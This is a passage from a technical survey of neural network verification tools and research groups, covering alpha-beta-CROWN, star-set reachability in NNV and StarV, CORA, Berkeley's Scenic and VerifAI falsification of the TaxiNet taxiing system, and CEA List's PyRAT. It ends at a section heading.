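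The team's most recent addition, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), uses linear bounds to discard inputs. In the example network, the first bound is y ≤ x1 + 2, so y can exceed 2.5 only if x1 is above 0.5, and the verifier can discard the other three quarters of the input region. The remaining quarter gives the same thinner triangles that Planet derived from the query, so y is at most 2.4 there and no split is necessary.

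Clipping can also tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, and it works whether the search splits inputs or neurons. According to the team's report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), clipping reduced both the size of the problem and the total running time by more than 50% on neural Lyapunov functions. These networks help to prove that a controller will bring a system back to a stable state.

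On small networks, where alpha-beta-CROWN can use a mixed-integer encoding instead, optimised slopes supply the neuron bounds.

### Six wins and a move to Illinois

Nine people at four universities won the VNN-COMP (2021) award. Zhang and Kolter were at Carnegie Mellon, Xu and Xue Lin at Northeastern, Wang and Jana at Columbia, and Shi, Yihan Wang and Hsieh at UCLA. Their verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, had the highest total score and solved the most problems on eight benchmarks. It won again in 2022 and 2023, according to Verified Intelligence, the developers' page on GitHub.

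Zhang then became a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), and the work moved with him. In 2024 he and Shi, who was still at UCLA, led the team. Five of the eight members were from UIUC, one was at Drexel University, and one was a Duke University student interning in Zhang's group. Writing for the university in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, Wyllie (2024) reports that they came first on every benchmark that year. She counts 21 benchmarks, while the competition report lists 20. The 2024 version included BICCOS and an improved GenBaB, but the ranking doesn't show how much either contributed.

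The team won in both 2025 and 2026. All its members in those years were from UIUC, with Xiangru Zhong as student lead and Zhang as faculty adviser. Of the nine people who won in 2021, only Zhang was on the 2026 team. The 2026 competition report still lists UCLA, Drexel, Duke and RWTH Aachen among the tool's organisations, presumably because of earlier contributions.

### Tuning, Gurobi and rounding

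A tool that wins VNN-COMP may not do as well with its default settings, because teams can choose their tools' parameters before the organisers release the final test problems. The developers of NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, say that their tool needs no such tuning, unlike many others. The alpha-beta-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately, only for reproducing the results, and asks people to use the main version for everything else. Users with a new kind of network may still have to find good settings themselves.

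Some benchmarks also require Gurobi, a closed-source solver that needs a licence. Its answers are not always reliable. In 2024 the alpha-beta-CROWN team helped to uncover an error in Marabou's competition version, and Marabou's developers found that Gurobi could report no solution on problems where they expected counterexamples. BICCOS reduces the dependence on such solvers, but in 2026 Ladner and colleagues still list a Gurobi licence as required for certain benchmarks.

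The most serious objection to alpha-beta-CROWN is that it does not account for rounding errors. Murray lists it among the verifiers that assume exact real arithmetic, even though Neurify, one of its ancestors, rounded outward. Users can choose between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The 64-bit option makes errors much smaller, but without outward rounding it does not guarantee that a bound just on the safe side of the limit is correct.

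## Reachability tools from hybrid-systems groups at Vanderbilt, Stony Brook and Munich, from 2019

Hybrid systems combine continuous change with sudden switches. In a heated room, for instance, the temperature changes smoothly while a thermostat turns the heater on and off. Reachability analysis computes the set of all states that such a system can reach from given starting states, or a somewhat larger set that includes them all and is easier to compute. If the computed set contains no unsafe state, the system stays safe no matter which of the given states it starts in.

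Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University, Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University and Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) came to neural networks from hybrid systems. They were used to closed loops, in which a controller's output changes the state of a machine, and that state becomes the controller's next input. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a typical case in which a network sets a car's acceleration every tenth of a second and the car in front suddenly brakes. Whether a particular acceleration is correct depends on where it leads, so engineers can require instead that the car keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. To check this, a tool has to follow the network and the car together through 50 decisions.

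### How errors grow in a loop

Small errors can become very large over that many steps. Suppose a vehicle's position p is between −1 and 1, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back to 0, by u = −0.5p. The new position is 0.5p. A tool that stores separate ranges for p and u adds −1 to 1 for the position and −0.5 to 0.5 for the move, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range is about −58 to 58, while the true one is about −0.001 to 0.001.

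The tool goes wrong because it has lost the connection between p and u, which star sets preserve. A star set consists of a centre, some basis vectors, and linear constraints on the basis vectors' coefficients. (A zonotope is a star set whose coefficients are constrained only to lie between −1 and 1.) If p is a coefficient a, then u is −0.5a, and their sum is exactly 0.5a. *NNV* (2020), the paper that introduced Vanderbilt's verifier, gives this shared set of coefficients as the reason stars can avoid the explosion of errors that the verifier's developers had seen with polyhedra.

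Researchers first used star sets to verify large linear systems. In a linear system, a tool can simulate the centre and each basis vector once, then combine the results to get the outcome for any starting state in the set. Multiplying by the weights of a network layer is also linear, so the tool applies the weights to the centre and basis vectors and leaves the constraints unchanged. Cutting a star in two is also simple because each half needs only one more constraint, whereas a zonotope that has been cut is usually no longer a zonotope.

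### The example network as four stars

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues turned this into an exact and an approximate algorithm for networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). On the example network, the exact algorithm goes as follows:

1. The input square is a star with its centre at (0, 0), the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients a1 and a2 between −1 and 1.
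2. The first layer turns the basis vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so z1 = a1 + a2 and z2 = a1 − a2.
3. Neuron 1 is unstable, so the algorithm cuts the star where a1 + a2 = 0. It leaves the positive half as it is and sets z1 to 0 in the other half.
4. Neuron 2 is unstable in both halves, so the algorithm cuts each of them where a1 − a2 = 0.

| Active neurons | Added constraints | y | Range of y |
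|---|---|---|---|
| Both | a1 + a2 ≥ 0, a1 − a2 ≥ 0 | 2·a1 | 0 to 2 |
| Neuron 1 | a1 + a2 ≥ 0, a1 − a2 ≤ 0 | a1 + a2 | 0 to 2 |
| Neuron 2 | a1 + a2 ≤ 0, a1 − a2 ≥ 0 | a1 − a2 | 0 to 2 |
| Neither | a1 + a2 ≤ 0, a1 − a2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together the four stars cover exactly the range from 0 to 2, so y is never above 2.5.

The exact stars also give every input that breaks a property, whereas most complete verifiers stop at the first counterexample. For example, the property "y is at most 1.5" is false. Because a1 and a2 are still the network's inputs, adding the constraint y > 1.5 to each star leaves all the inputs that break the property, which are those with x1 above 0.75 or x1 + |x2| above 1.5. An engineer could use this region to decide where the controller needs more training.

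The approximate algorithm gives each unstable neuron a new coefficient for its output, constrained by the three sides of Planet's triangle, instead of cutting the star. For neuron 1, the constraints are a3 ≥ 0, a3 ≥ a1 + a2 and a3 ≤ (a1 + a2)/2 + 1. Neuron 2 gets a4 in the same way. Then y = a3 + a4, which is at most a1 + 2, so the single star gives a range of 0 to 3, compared with −1 to 3 for the zonotope. The star is more precise, but finding its lowest or highest value requires solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope requires only a sum.

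### Why exact analysis gets stuck

Each unstable neuron can cut every existing star in two, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n stars. The real number is usually much smaller because, after a few cuts, many stars lie entirely on one side of the next cut, and some combinations are empty, as in the Venus example. The stars are independent, so processor cores can work on them in parallel.

This is often not enough, even for the small ACAS Xu networks. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) checked property 3 from the Reluplex study on 20 of them. With a limit of 15 minutes each, the exact algorithm proved the property for eight networks, refuted it for three and timed out on nine. The approximate one proved it for ten, refuted it for three and left seven undecided, in an average of 0.7 seconds. The exact algorithm probably proved fewer partly because it computes everything the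 network can output, when the question is only whether one particular kind of output is possible.

### NNV from 2020 to 2023

NNV (Neural Network Verification) is a toolbox for MATLAB, the commercial programming environment that many control engineers use. According to Vanderbilt University's *NNV Design Studio*, the US defence research agency DARPA partly funded it through its Assured Autonomy programme. The 2020 version could analyse feed-forward and convolutional networks on their own, as well as closed loops with a network and a plant (the machine under control).

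ImageStar, also from 2020, made it practical to verify convolutional networks. An ImageStar is a star whose centre and basis vectors are images. If an attacker can change two patches of a photo, each by a single amount, the star needs only the original photo and two basis images. NNV can run all three through a convolutional layer like ordinary pictures. This let NNV handle attacks on a classifier as large as VGG16. However, if every pixel can change independently, the star needs about 150,000 basis images.

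*NNV 2.0* (2023), by Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, described a version that covered more kinds of network, including recurrent networks, which process sequences, segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, and neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network describes how fast something changes. A new "relaxed" method saved time by solving linear programs for only some of the neurons and using rougher bounds for the rest. Relaxing too many neurons could make proofs fail on the ACAS Xu networks. Tumlin and colleagues proved property 3 for only one of the 20 networks when half of the neurons were relaxed.

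By 2026 NNV was using these methods one after another. In that year's competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, it first ran the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it tried relaxed stars, then a tighter approximation, and finally the exact algorithm if the network was small enough.

### NNV3's general star

Most of what is new in NNV3 follows from one observation. Nothing in the definition of a star requires the centre to be a list of numbers or an image. Tumlin and colleagues define a star as all the objects x with

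x = c + a1·v1 + ... + am·vm, where P·a ≤ q

Here c is the centre, v1 to vm are the basis vectors, and the matrix P and the vector q hold the constraints on the coefficients. The centre and basis vectors can be arrays of any shape. With four-dimensional arrays, the star describes a set of videos, and NNV3 calls it a VolumeStar. A GraphStar also stores which nodes of a graph are connected. Each type uses the same code for the linear steps, so a developer adding another kind of data mainly has to program its layers.

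A ModelStar describes uncertain weights instead of uncertain inputs. Suppose the example network's input is fixed at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, but hardware faults or compression could change the weight of x2 in neuron 1 from 1 to 1 + d. Then z1 = 1.5 + 0.5d. Because this is linear in d, the star can use d as a coefficient, and the result for that layer is exact. If x2 can also vary, z1 contains the product d·x2, which a star cannot represent exactly, so NNV3 has to approximate it.

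Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers. They let the weights of one layer change by up to 0.2% of the layer's range, about the rounding error from storing weights as 8-bit numbers. ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their labels, compared with 13 for an earlier method, Certificated-Robust. The proof accounts for rounding in the weights but not in the sums an 8-bit chip computes with them, so it does not yet certify a compressed network as it would run on the chip.

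The other tests were small, and Tumlin and colleagues present them as demonstrations of feasibility. For video, they used a network that classifies four-frame clips of digits, and let every pixel change by up to 3/255. NNV3 proved seven of ten clips robust in an average of 36 seconds each, and left three undecided. For graphs, they used networks that predict voltages in a 24-node power grid. These networks update each node by adding up numbers from its neighbours, which is linear, so only the activation functions reduce precision.

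NNV3 can also check fairness. In tests of two networks on census data, it proved for 87% to 89% of people that changing their sensitive attribute would not change the prediction. When the other attributes could also change by up to 0.10, the share fell to 22% for one network and 27% for the other.

For networks too large for stars, NNV3 offers a statistical method. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network, measures the model's errors on 9,230 random inputs, and widens the model's output set to allow for them. With 99.9% confidence, the resulting set contains the network's output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way. Tumlin and colleagues used this method to check three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, and got the answer "holds" for each in about two minutes. But a counterexample could be among the remaining 0.1% of inputs, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs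 at random. NNV also used the method in VNN-COMP 2026, where it came fifth, so some of its answers there may be statistical and not proofs.

### nnenum and StarV

Bak co-wrote the 2020 NNV paper, and his verifier, nnenum, also uses star sets. It handles the doubling problem with several levels of abstraction. At each stage it tries a rough but fast shape first, then a more precise one, and cuts a star only if neither is enough to decide the property. This is essentially branch and bound with stars as the bounding method, and on the example network it ends with the same three cases as Oxford's search, instead of four stars. On a large network, an early proof can avoid thousands of cuts, and the method is still complete because it can always keep cutting.

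nnenum runs on CPUs, unlike Oxford's later verifiers. It came eleventh in 2026, but it entered only 12 of the 30 benchmarks, which limits its score however fast it is. Stony Brook's newer tool, vibecheck, also uses stars and came second.

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists Hoang-Dung Tran, first author of the 2019 star paper, at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and still on the NNV team. He also developed StarV, which he and his colleagues presented in 2025. StarV adds quantitative analysis, calculating how likely a property is to fail as well as determining whether it can.

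StarV assigns a probability distribution to the coefficients of a star. The exact algorithm already finds all the inputs that break a property, so StarV only needs to calculate their total probability. In the example network, the inputs that break "y is at most 1.5" make up 9/64 of the square, so if all inputs are equally likely, the property fails with a probability of about 14%. Oxford's work on preimages uses relaxations to bound the same kind of probability. StarV's exact method is more precise but still has the doubling problem. The result is only as accurate as the assumed distribution, which someone has to estimate for a real aircraft or car.

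### CORA

CORA, the Continuous Reachability Analyzer, is older than the other tools in this section. Althoff published an introduction to it in 2015. At that time, the MATLAB toolbox computed the reachable states of linear and nonlinear systems using many set shapes, but it did not handle neural networks. The group later added them as another kind of component.

For closed loops, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. In an ordinary zonotope, each varying number appears only on its own. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of these numbers, so it can describe curved sets. For example, the points (e, e²) with e between −1 and 1 form part of a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope can only enclose in a wider shape with straight sides. A robot's or aircraft's equations of motion bend the set of possible states, so using straight-sided shapes would add new errors at each step.

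When CORA checks a network by itself, as in VNN-COMP, it uses ordinary zonotopes, which are better suited to GPUs. It stores many of them in one array and multiplies them together by a layer's weights. It can split both inputs and neurons, and between splits it shrinks the input region by working back from the property. In the example network, this shrinking discards all inputs with x1 below 0.5 and proves the property without any split. Planet and alpha-beta-CROWN's clipping do the same without zonotopes.

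CORA can also train networks. Like ETH Zurich's DiffAI, its set-based training adjusts the weights using whole sets of inputs instead of single ones. The Munich group has also applied it to controllers that learn by trial and error.

### Four tools and a robot

The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) includes a contest for closed loops, which, unlike VNN-COMP, doesn't rank the tools. Its category for neural network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. The tools were CORA; JuliaReach, from researchers in Denmark, Uruguay and Mexico; immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology; and CROWN-Reach, from the alpha-beta-CROWN team in Illinois. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's bounds for the network with polynomial approximations for the plant.

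One benchmark tests how training affects verification. A robot starts somewhere in a small square around the point (3, 3). After six seconds, it must be within half a unit of (0, 0) in both coordinates, without touching an obstacle on the way. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons controls the robot's steering and speed, updating its commands every 0.2 seconds. The benchmark has two versions of this network, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and one trained on sets.

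| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 135 s | Proved in 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result listed | Proved in 33 s, for a modified system |

All four tools succeeded on the controller trained on sets, but only two succeeded on the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting square into 640 parts for the standard controller but only 25 for the set-trained one. CORA ran about 180 times faster on the set-trained controller, and CROWN-Reach about six times faster. CORA's developers work on this training method, so it may favour the kind of set CORA uses. Even so, the choice of training made a bigger difference to CORA than the choice of tool did for either controller.

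The result for immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of every 0.2 seconds, which can change the answer. In a benchmark with a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its goal, while immrax found a violation. Both answers can be right, since they concern different systems.

The networks in this contest have at most about a thousand neurons, which is tiny by VNN-COMP standards. The difficulty comes from running them repeatedly. No tool solved the benchmark about docking a spacecraft, where all the simulations looked stable but CORA's reachable set kept growing over the 40 seconds until it was useless. For a drone with 12 state variables, CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach almost an hour, while JuliaReach was not precise enough. Experience with plants still seems to matter more here than fast bounds on the network.

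NNV took part in 2025, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) listed five tools. It did not enter in 2026, although Vanderbilt researchers were lead authors on that year's report.

### What MATLAB gave and what it cost

MATLAB was a natural choice for these groups because controller designers already used it and could check a network in the same environment as the rest of the design. The ARCH organisers still distribute their plant models in simple formats such as MATLAB functions. Using MATLAB also let the groups share code. NNV's GitHub page, *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, lists CORA as a dependency, so Vanderbilt did not have to write its own analysis of nonlinear plants.

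Most people who train networks use Python. To use NNV, they need a MATLAB licence and extra packages to load PyTorch or TensorFlow models. Of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, only NNV and CORA require a MATLAB licence. NNV's sound methods run only on CPUs, while its statistical method uses a GPU. MATLAB can't fully explain this, since CORA runs on GPUs. The linear programs that stars require are probably a larger obstacle, because they are harder to run in parallel than the matrix multiplications used for zonotopes.

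MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, now has its own verification library, which Tumlin and colleagues compared with NNV3. For properties like those of ACAS Xu, the library offers only interval bounds. It proved none of the 40 cases, while NNV3's approximate stars proved 19. For local robustness, the library offers DeepPoly. On a small digit classifier, both tools proved all 25 images robust at every distance tested. The library took about 10 seconds at each distance, while NNV3's time rose from 6 to 35 seconds as the distance increased.

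Vanderbilt built n2v, a Python successor to NNV, to address the licence problem. It works directly with PyTorch models, and all of its software is open source, including HiGHS, which solves the linear programs in batches. It supports stars, zonotopes and boxes, the statistical method, and a gradient-based search for counterexamples. In 2026, its first year in VNN-COMP, n2v entered every benchmark and came eighth, three places behind NNV.

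## Simulation-based falsification at Berkeley, from 2019

Hybrid-systems tools can prove properties of a closed loop if someone supplies equations for the machine and the network has only a few inputs. Cars that drive by camera don't meet these conditions, because their networks may receive more than a million pixel values, which depend on the street, the weather and other road users. Sanjit Seshia's group at the University of California, Berkeley, had a background in SMT solving and the verification of cyber-physical systems (physical machines controlled by computers). For systems like these cars, it mostly gave up on proofs and searched for failures in simulation.

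*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) gives reasons for using simulation-based falsification. Recognising people is hard to specify, perhaps impossible, but it is easy to require that the whole car keep a minimum distance from every object, and this requirement can be stated without referring to the network. A verifier also needs a model of the environment. The usual approach is to allow anything that might happen, but in city traffic this would produce too many false alarms, because some crashes are unavoidable if other drivers can do anything at all. There was also a precedent in hardware design, where engineers check simulated circuits against formal specifications without expecting a proof, and Seshia and colleagues count this as formal verification.

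### Which mistakes matter

A classifier's mistake is dangerous only if it makes the whole system fail. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, used this to narrow the search. One of their test systems was an emergency brake that must not let a car hit a stationary car ahead. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that an image classifier has to spot the obstacle. The search goes as follows:

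1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one and simulate many starting speeds and distances. Any crash here is the fault of the rest of the system.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong. If the car still stops in time, the classifier makes no difference.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier but not with the wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty.
4. Look for images in this region that the real classifier gets wrong, and simulate the complete system with them.

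Dreossi and colleagues tested image classifiers used for automatic braking in a simulated car, varying only the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the image. AlexNet, an early image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. Starting at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres away, the simulated car crashed when the other car was in the middle but stopped in time when it was to one side. Inception-v3, a newer classifier, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this was harmless because the brake uses radar at that distance.

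The region of uncertainty can leave out some dangerous cases, because a classifier that alternates between right and wrong answers could in principle cause a crash that would not happen if it were always right or always wrong.

### Scenic

To test a system in simulation, someone has to decide what to simulate. Placing a dozen cars at random would leave some of them sideways across the road and others inside one another. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language for describing more sensible scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and running it draws one of them. One of their examples, a badly parked car, goes like this in plain words:

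- The camera car is somewhere on the road, facing along it.
- There is a spot somewhere on the part of the kerb that the camera can see.
- Another car is half a metre from that spot, turned 10 to 20 degrees to either side of the road's direction.

Scenic automatically requires that objects not overlap, lie within the mapped area and be visible to the camera. Users can add other requirements, such as that the second car must face roughly towards the first.

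To generate a scene, Scenic samples a value for everything the program leaves open, such as a spot 30 metres ahead, an angle of 14 degrees to the left and a particular model of car. It has to choose the model before the position, because the half-metre gap is measured to the side of the car, so the location of the car's centre depends on its width. Scenic determines this order automatically. If the scene breaks a requirement, Scenic discards it and starts again.

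Discarding scenes that fail a requirement doesn't change the relative likelihood of those that remain. If a program draws x evenly between 0 and 1 and requires x to be above 0.5, Scenic discards half the draws, and the rest are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If a requirement can never be met, Scenic keeps drawing forever. Fremont and colleagues found that reasonable scenarios took at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds. Ruling out unworkable positions in advance, such as those too close to the edge of the road for a car to fit, could cut the number of attempts to a third or less.

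They also used Scenic to improve a car detector that had trouble when one car partly hid another. They replaced 250 of its 5,000 training images with Scenic-generated images of overlapping cars. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, rose from 62.8% to 68.9% on overlapping cars and stayed at about 73% on images like those in the original training set.

### VerifAI's loop

VerifAI, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, presented as a toolkit for designing and analysing systems with learned parts, turns this into a search. It works on an abstract feature space, made up of quantities such as the time of day and the positions of cars, and leaves the pixels to the simulator. The loop has four steps:

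1. Choose a value for each feature, either directly or through a Scenic program.
2. Run the whole system in the simulator.
3. Score the run against the requirement.
4. Record the result and use it, if the search method can, to choose the next values.

Users can write the requirement in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to words like "always" and "eventually". Each run then gets a score, called robustness, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. The size of the score shows how far the run was from the boundary between the two.

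Suppose an aircraft must get within 1.5 metres of a runway's centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay within that distance. It starts 6 metres away, is 1.2 metres away after 10 seconds, and never strays further. Its smallest margin from then on is 1.5 − 1.2, so the score is 0.3. If it later drifted to 2 metres, the score would be −0.5. A yes-or-no answer would treat a near miss like a perfect run, whereas a low positive score indicates that the search is close to finding a failure.

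Some of VerifAI's search methods ignore the scores, including random sampling and Halton sequences, which spread the samples more evenly. Cross-entropy sampling uses the scores to shift its probabilities towards values that produced bad runs. Bayesian optimisation builds a model of how the score depends on the features and uses it to pick the next test.

In one experiment, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. VerifAI found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An attack on individual pixels would be unlikely to find such a simple explanation.

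### TaxiNet

The fullest test of VerifAI was on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. As Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, a network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started the aircraft up to 8 metres away, so for these the researchers used the weaker requirement from the example above, which gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres.

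Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't target known gaps in the training data. They connected VerifAI to X-Plane, a flight simulator, and varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Each run lasted 30 seconds.

TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway altogether in 9.1%. Plotting the scores against each feature revealed several problems:

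- TaxiNet did consistently badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- It veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear.
- Its performance was erratic on clear afternoons.

The last of these was puzzling, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The researchers compared images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moves across the picture after noon, and that clouds make it much fainter. They repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, and the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also reran the failures with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network had caused the failures, not the controller.

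They then retrained the network on new images from Scenic, without increasing the size of the training set.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the failures linked to the time of day and the clouds, but it didn't solve the problem at the crossing, even with extra images from that spot. The aircraft now rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed by several metres, and it did worse elsewhere than with the other retrained networks. The comparison somewhat favours retraining, because the new training images came from much the same scenarios as the test runs.

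Adding the failures to the training set did not work well. The researchers took the network with 82%, added 20% more images to its training set and trained it further. Ordinary random scenes raised the share to 85%. Scenes from the conditions where cross-entropy sampling had found failures left it at 82%, and scenes of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%. Fremont and colleagues write that even the best version, which failed 14% of the time, is nowhere near good enough for a safety-critical system, although Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

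### From the simulator to the test track

A failure in the simulator is a real counterexample for the simulated system, but as with any falsification, a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. In the example network, "y is at most 1.99" is false, but only about 0.25% of inputs violate it, so a hundred random inputs would miss all of them about 78% of the time.

If 4,000 random runs had all succeeded, the failure rate would be below 0.075% with 95% confidence, provided that real conditions followed the same distribution and the simulator was accurate. A search that uses scores to choose its tests doesn't support this claim in the same way, because its samples aren't independent draws from one distribution.

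Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the simulator's accuracy with a real self-driving car at a test site in California. They used an accurate digital copy of the site to simulate 1,294 versions of a scenario in which the car turns right and a pedestrian hesitates while crossing. About 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. They then repeated seven of these versions on the track with a dummy, in 23 runs.

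| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

This makes simulation a good way to choose tests. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. If random track runs failed as rarely as the simulated ones, it would take about 50 runs on average to find one failure. But the sample is small, and individual runs could differ a lot from their simulations. In one case the car came within 5.85 metres of the pedestrian in the simulator and within 1.94 metres on the track.

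Fremont and colleagues also compared whole simulated and real trajectories, using a distance that measures the worst mismatch in position or timing. If this distance is small enough, guarantees about the simulation carry over to the real system. The distance averaged between 5 and 11 metres or seconds on the four runs they could compare, and they concluded that simulation alone could not yet support guarantees.

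The collision was the only one of the six unsafe runs that came from a failure to detect the pedestrian. In four others, the car's planning software kept switching between giving way and overtaking, and in the last it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Proving the image network robust would not have prevented the other five.

Track tests are too slow to check every simulated failure, so *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding the same situations in recordings of real driving. The algorithm takes a Scenic program and checks whether a recording's starting positions could have come from it, and whether each vehicle then did something the program allows at every step. Researchers can run the system on the matching recordings to see if it still fails. If no recording matches,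 the data set lacks that situation. The method supports only part of Scenic and depends on accurate labels for what each vehicle was doing.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a system that gives similar answers for a real scene and its simulated copy relies on the same evidence in both.

### Watching the assumptions

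Seshia and colleagues also proposed, in their 2016 paper, checking the remaining assumptions while the system is running. The designer identifies conditions under which the system meets its requirement, and the system monitors whether they still hold. For TaxiNet, a monitor might warn the pilot on a clear afternoon or near a crossing. In 2022, Hazem Torfah, Seshia and others published work on learning such monitors for a system's operational design domain, the range of conditions it is meant to work in. A monitor learned from simulations can still miss dangers that never occurred in them.

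*ScenicProver* (2025) moves back towards verification. It presents a framework for drawing probabilistic conclusions about a system from evidence about its components. Probabilistic guarantees suit systems modelled in Scenic, because Scenic already describes the environment as a probability distribution.

### Users and developers

Scenic has grown beyond still images. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes vehicles that move and react, such as a parked car that pulls out when another gets close. *GzScenic* (2021) connected the language to Gazebo, a robot simulator. Scenic could not arrange objects in three dimensions at the time, but version 3.0, which its developers presented in 2023, can.

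Scenic also works without VerifAI, and other researchers now use it. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses it for a benchmark of self-driving systems. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) turns crash reports into Scenic programs and generates 2,000 variations of each crash. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes write Scenic programs.

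The Berkeley group published both tools as open source on GitHub. Daniel Fremont, who led the work on Scenic as a Berkeley student, is now at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Torfah is in Gothenburg. Fremont and Torfah were still working on Scenic with Seshia in 2025.

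## French research institutes and verification for aerospace and defence

While Berkeley was testing Boeing's taxiing system in a simulator, public research institutes in France were working on proofs with Airbus and other companies in regulated industries. These companies must convince an outside authority that their systems are safe, and a proof is one kind of evidence they can offer.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation in France in the 1970s. Their group at the École normale supérieure in Paris later built Astrée, which Airbus has used to show that flight control software is free of run-time errors such as division by zero. CEA List, a research institute of the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission, works with the national computer science institute, Inria, to develop Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs.

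CEA List started work on PyRAT, the Python Reachability Assessment Tool, in 2019. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) point out that, unlike the programs PyRAT's methods were made for, a neural network has no loops and allocates no memory, but works with huge matrices.

### PyRAT's zonotopes

PyRAT can analyse a network with several abstract domains at once and keep only the values that all of them allow. By default it includes intervals, because they take little computation. In the example network, intervals bound y between 0 and 4 and a zonotope bounds it between −1 and 3, so together they bound it between 0 and 3.

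A constrained zonotope improves the lower bound without help from intervals. It starts from the ordinary zonotope and adds two constraints for each unstable ReLU, that its output is at least 0 and at least its input. These are the two lower sides of Planet's triangle. To find the lowest value of y, PyRAT subtracts each constraint multiplied by a number that is 0 or more. Using only the constraints that both ReLU outputs are at least 0, with the same multiplier m, the example gives:

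y − m·(ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)) = (1 − m)·y

The plain zonotope gives y a lower bound of −1, so for m between 0 and 1 the new lower bound is −(1 − m). It rises from −1 at m = 0 to the exact answer, 0, at m = 1. As with MN-BaB, every allowed multiplier gives a valid bound, and PyRAT improves the multipliers by gradient ascent. A linear programming solver could also find the best bound, but Lemesle and colleagues didn't use one because such solvers often make rounding errors. The constraints leave the upper bound at 3, so PyRAT still has to split the problem to prove that y is at most 2.5.

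PyRAT also supports hybrid zonotopes, in which some of the variables can only be −1 or 1. These can represent a ReLU exactly, but checking a property then requires mixed-integer programming, much as Imperial's method does.

PyRAT rewrites some networks to suit its domains. For example, it computes the larger of two values a and b as ReLU(a − b) + b, which uses one ReLU instead of the three in an earlier conversion. *CAISAR* (2022) reports that PyRAT had more precise approximations of sigmoid and tanh than the similar domains in ETH Zurich's ERAN.

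### Splitting inputs or neurons

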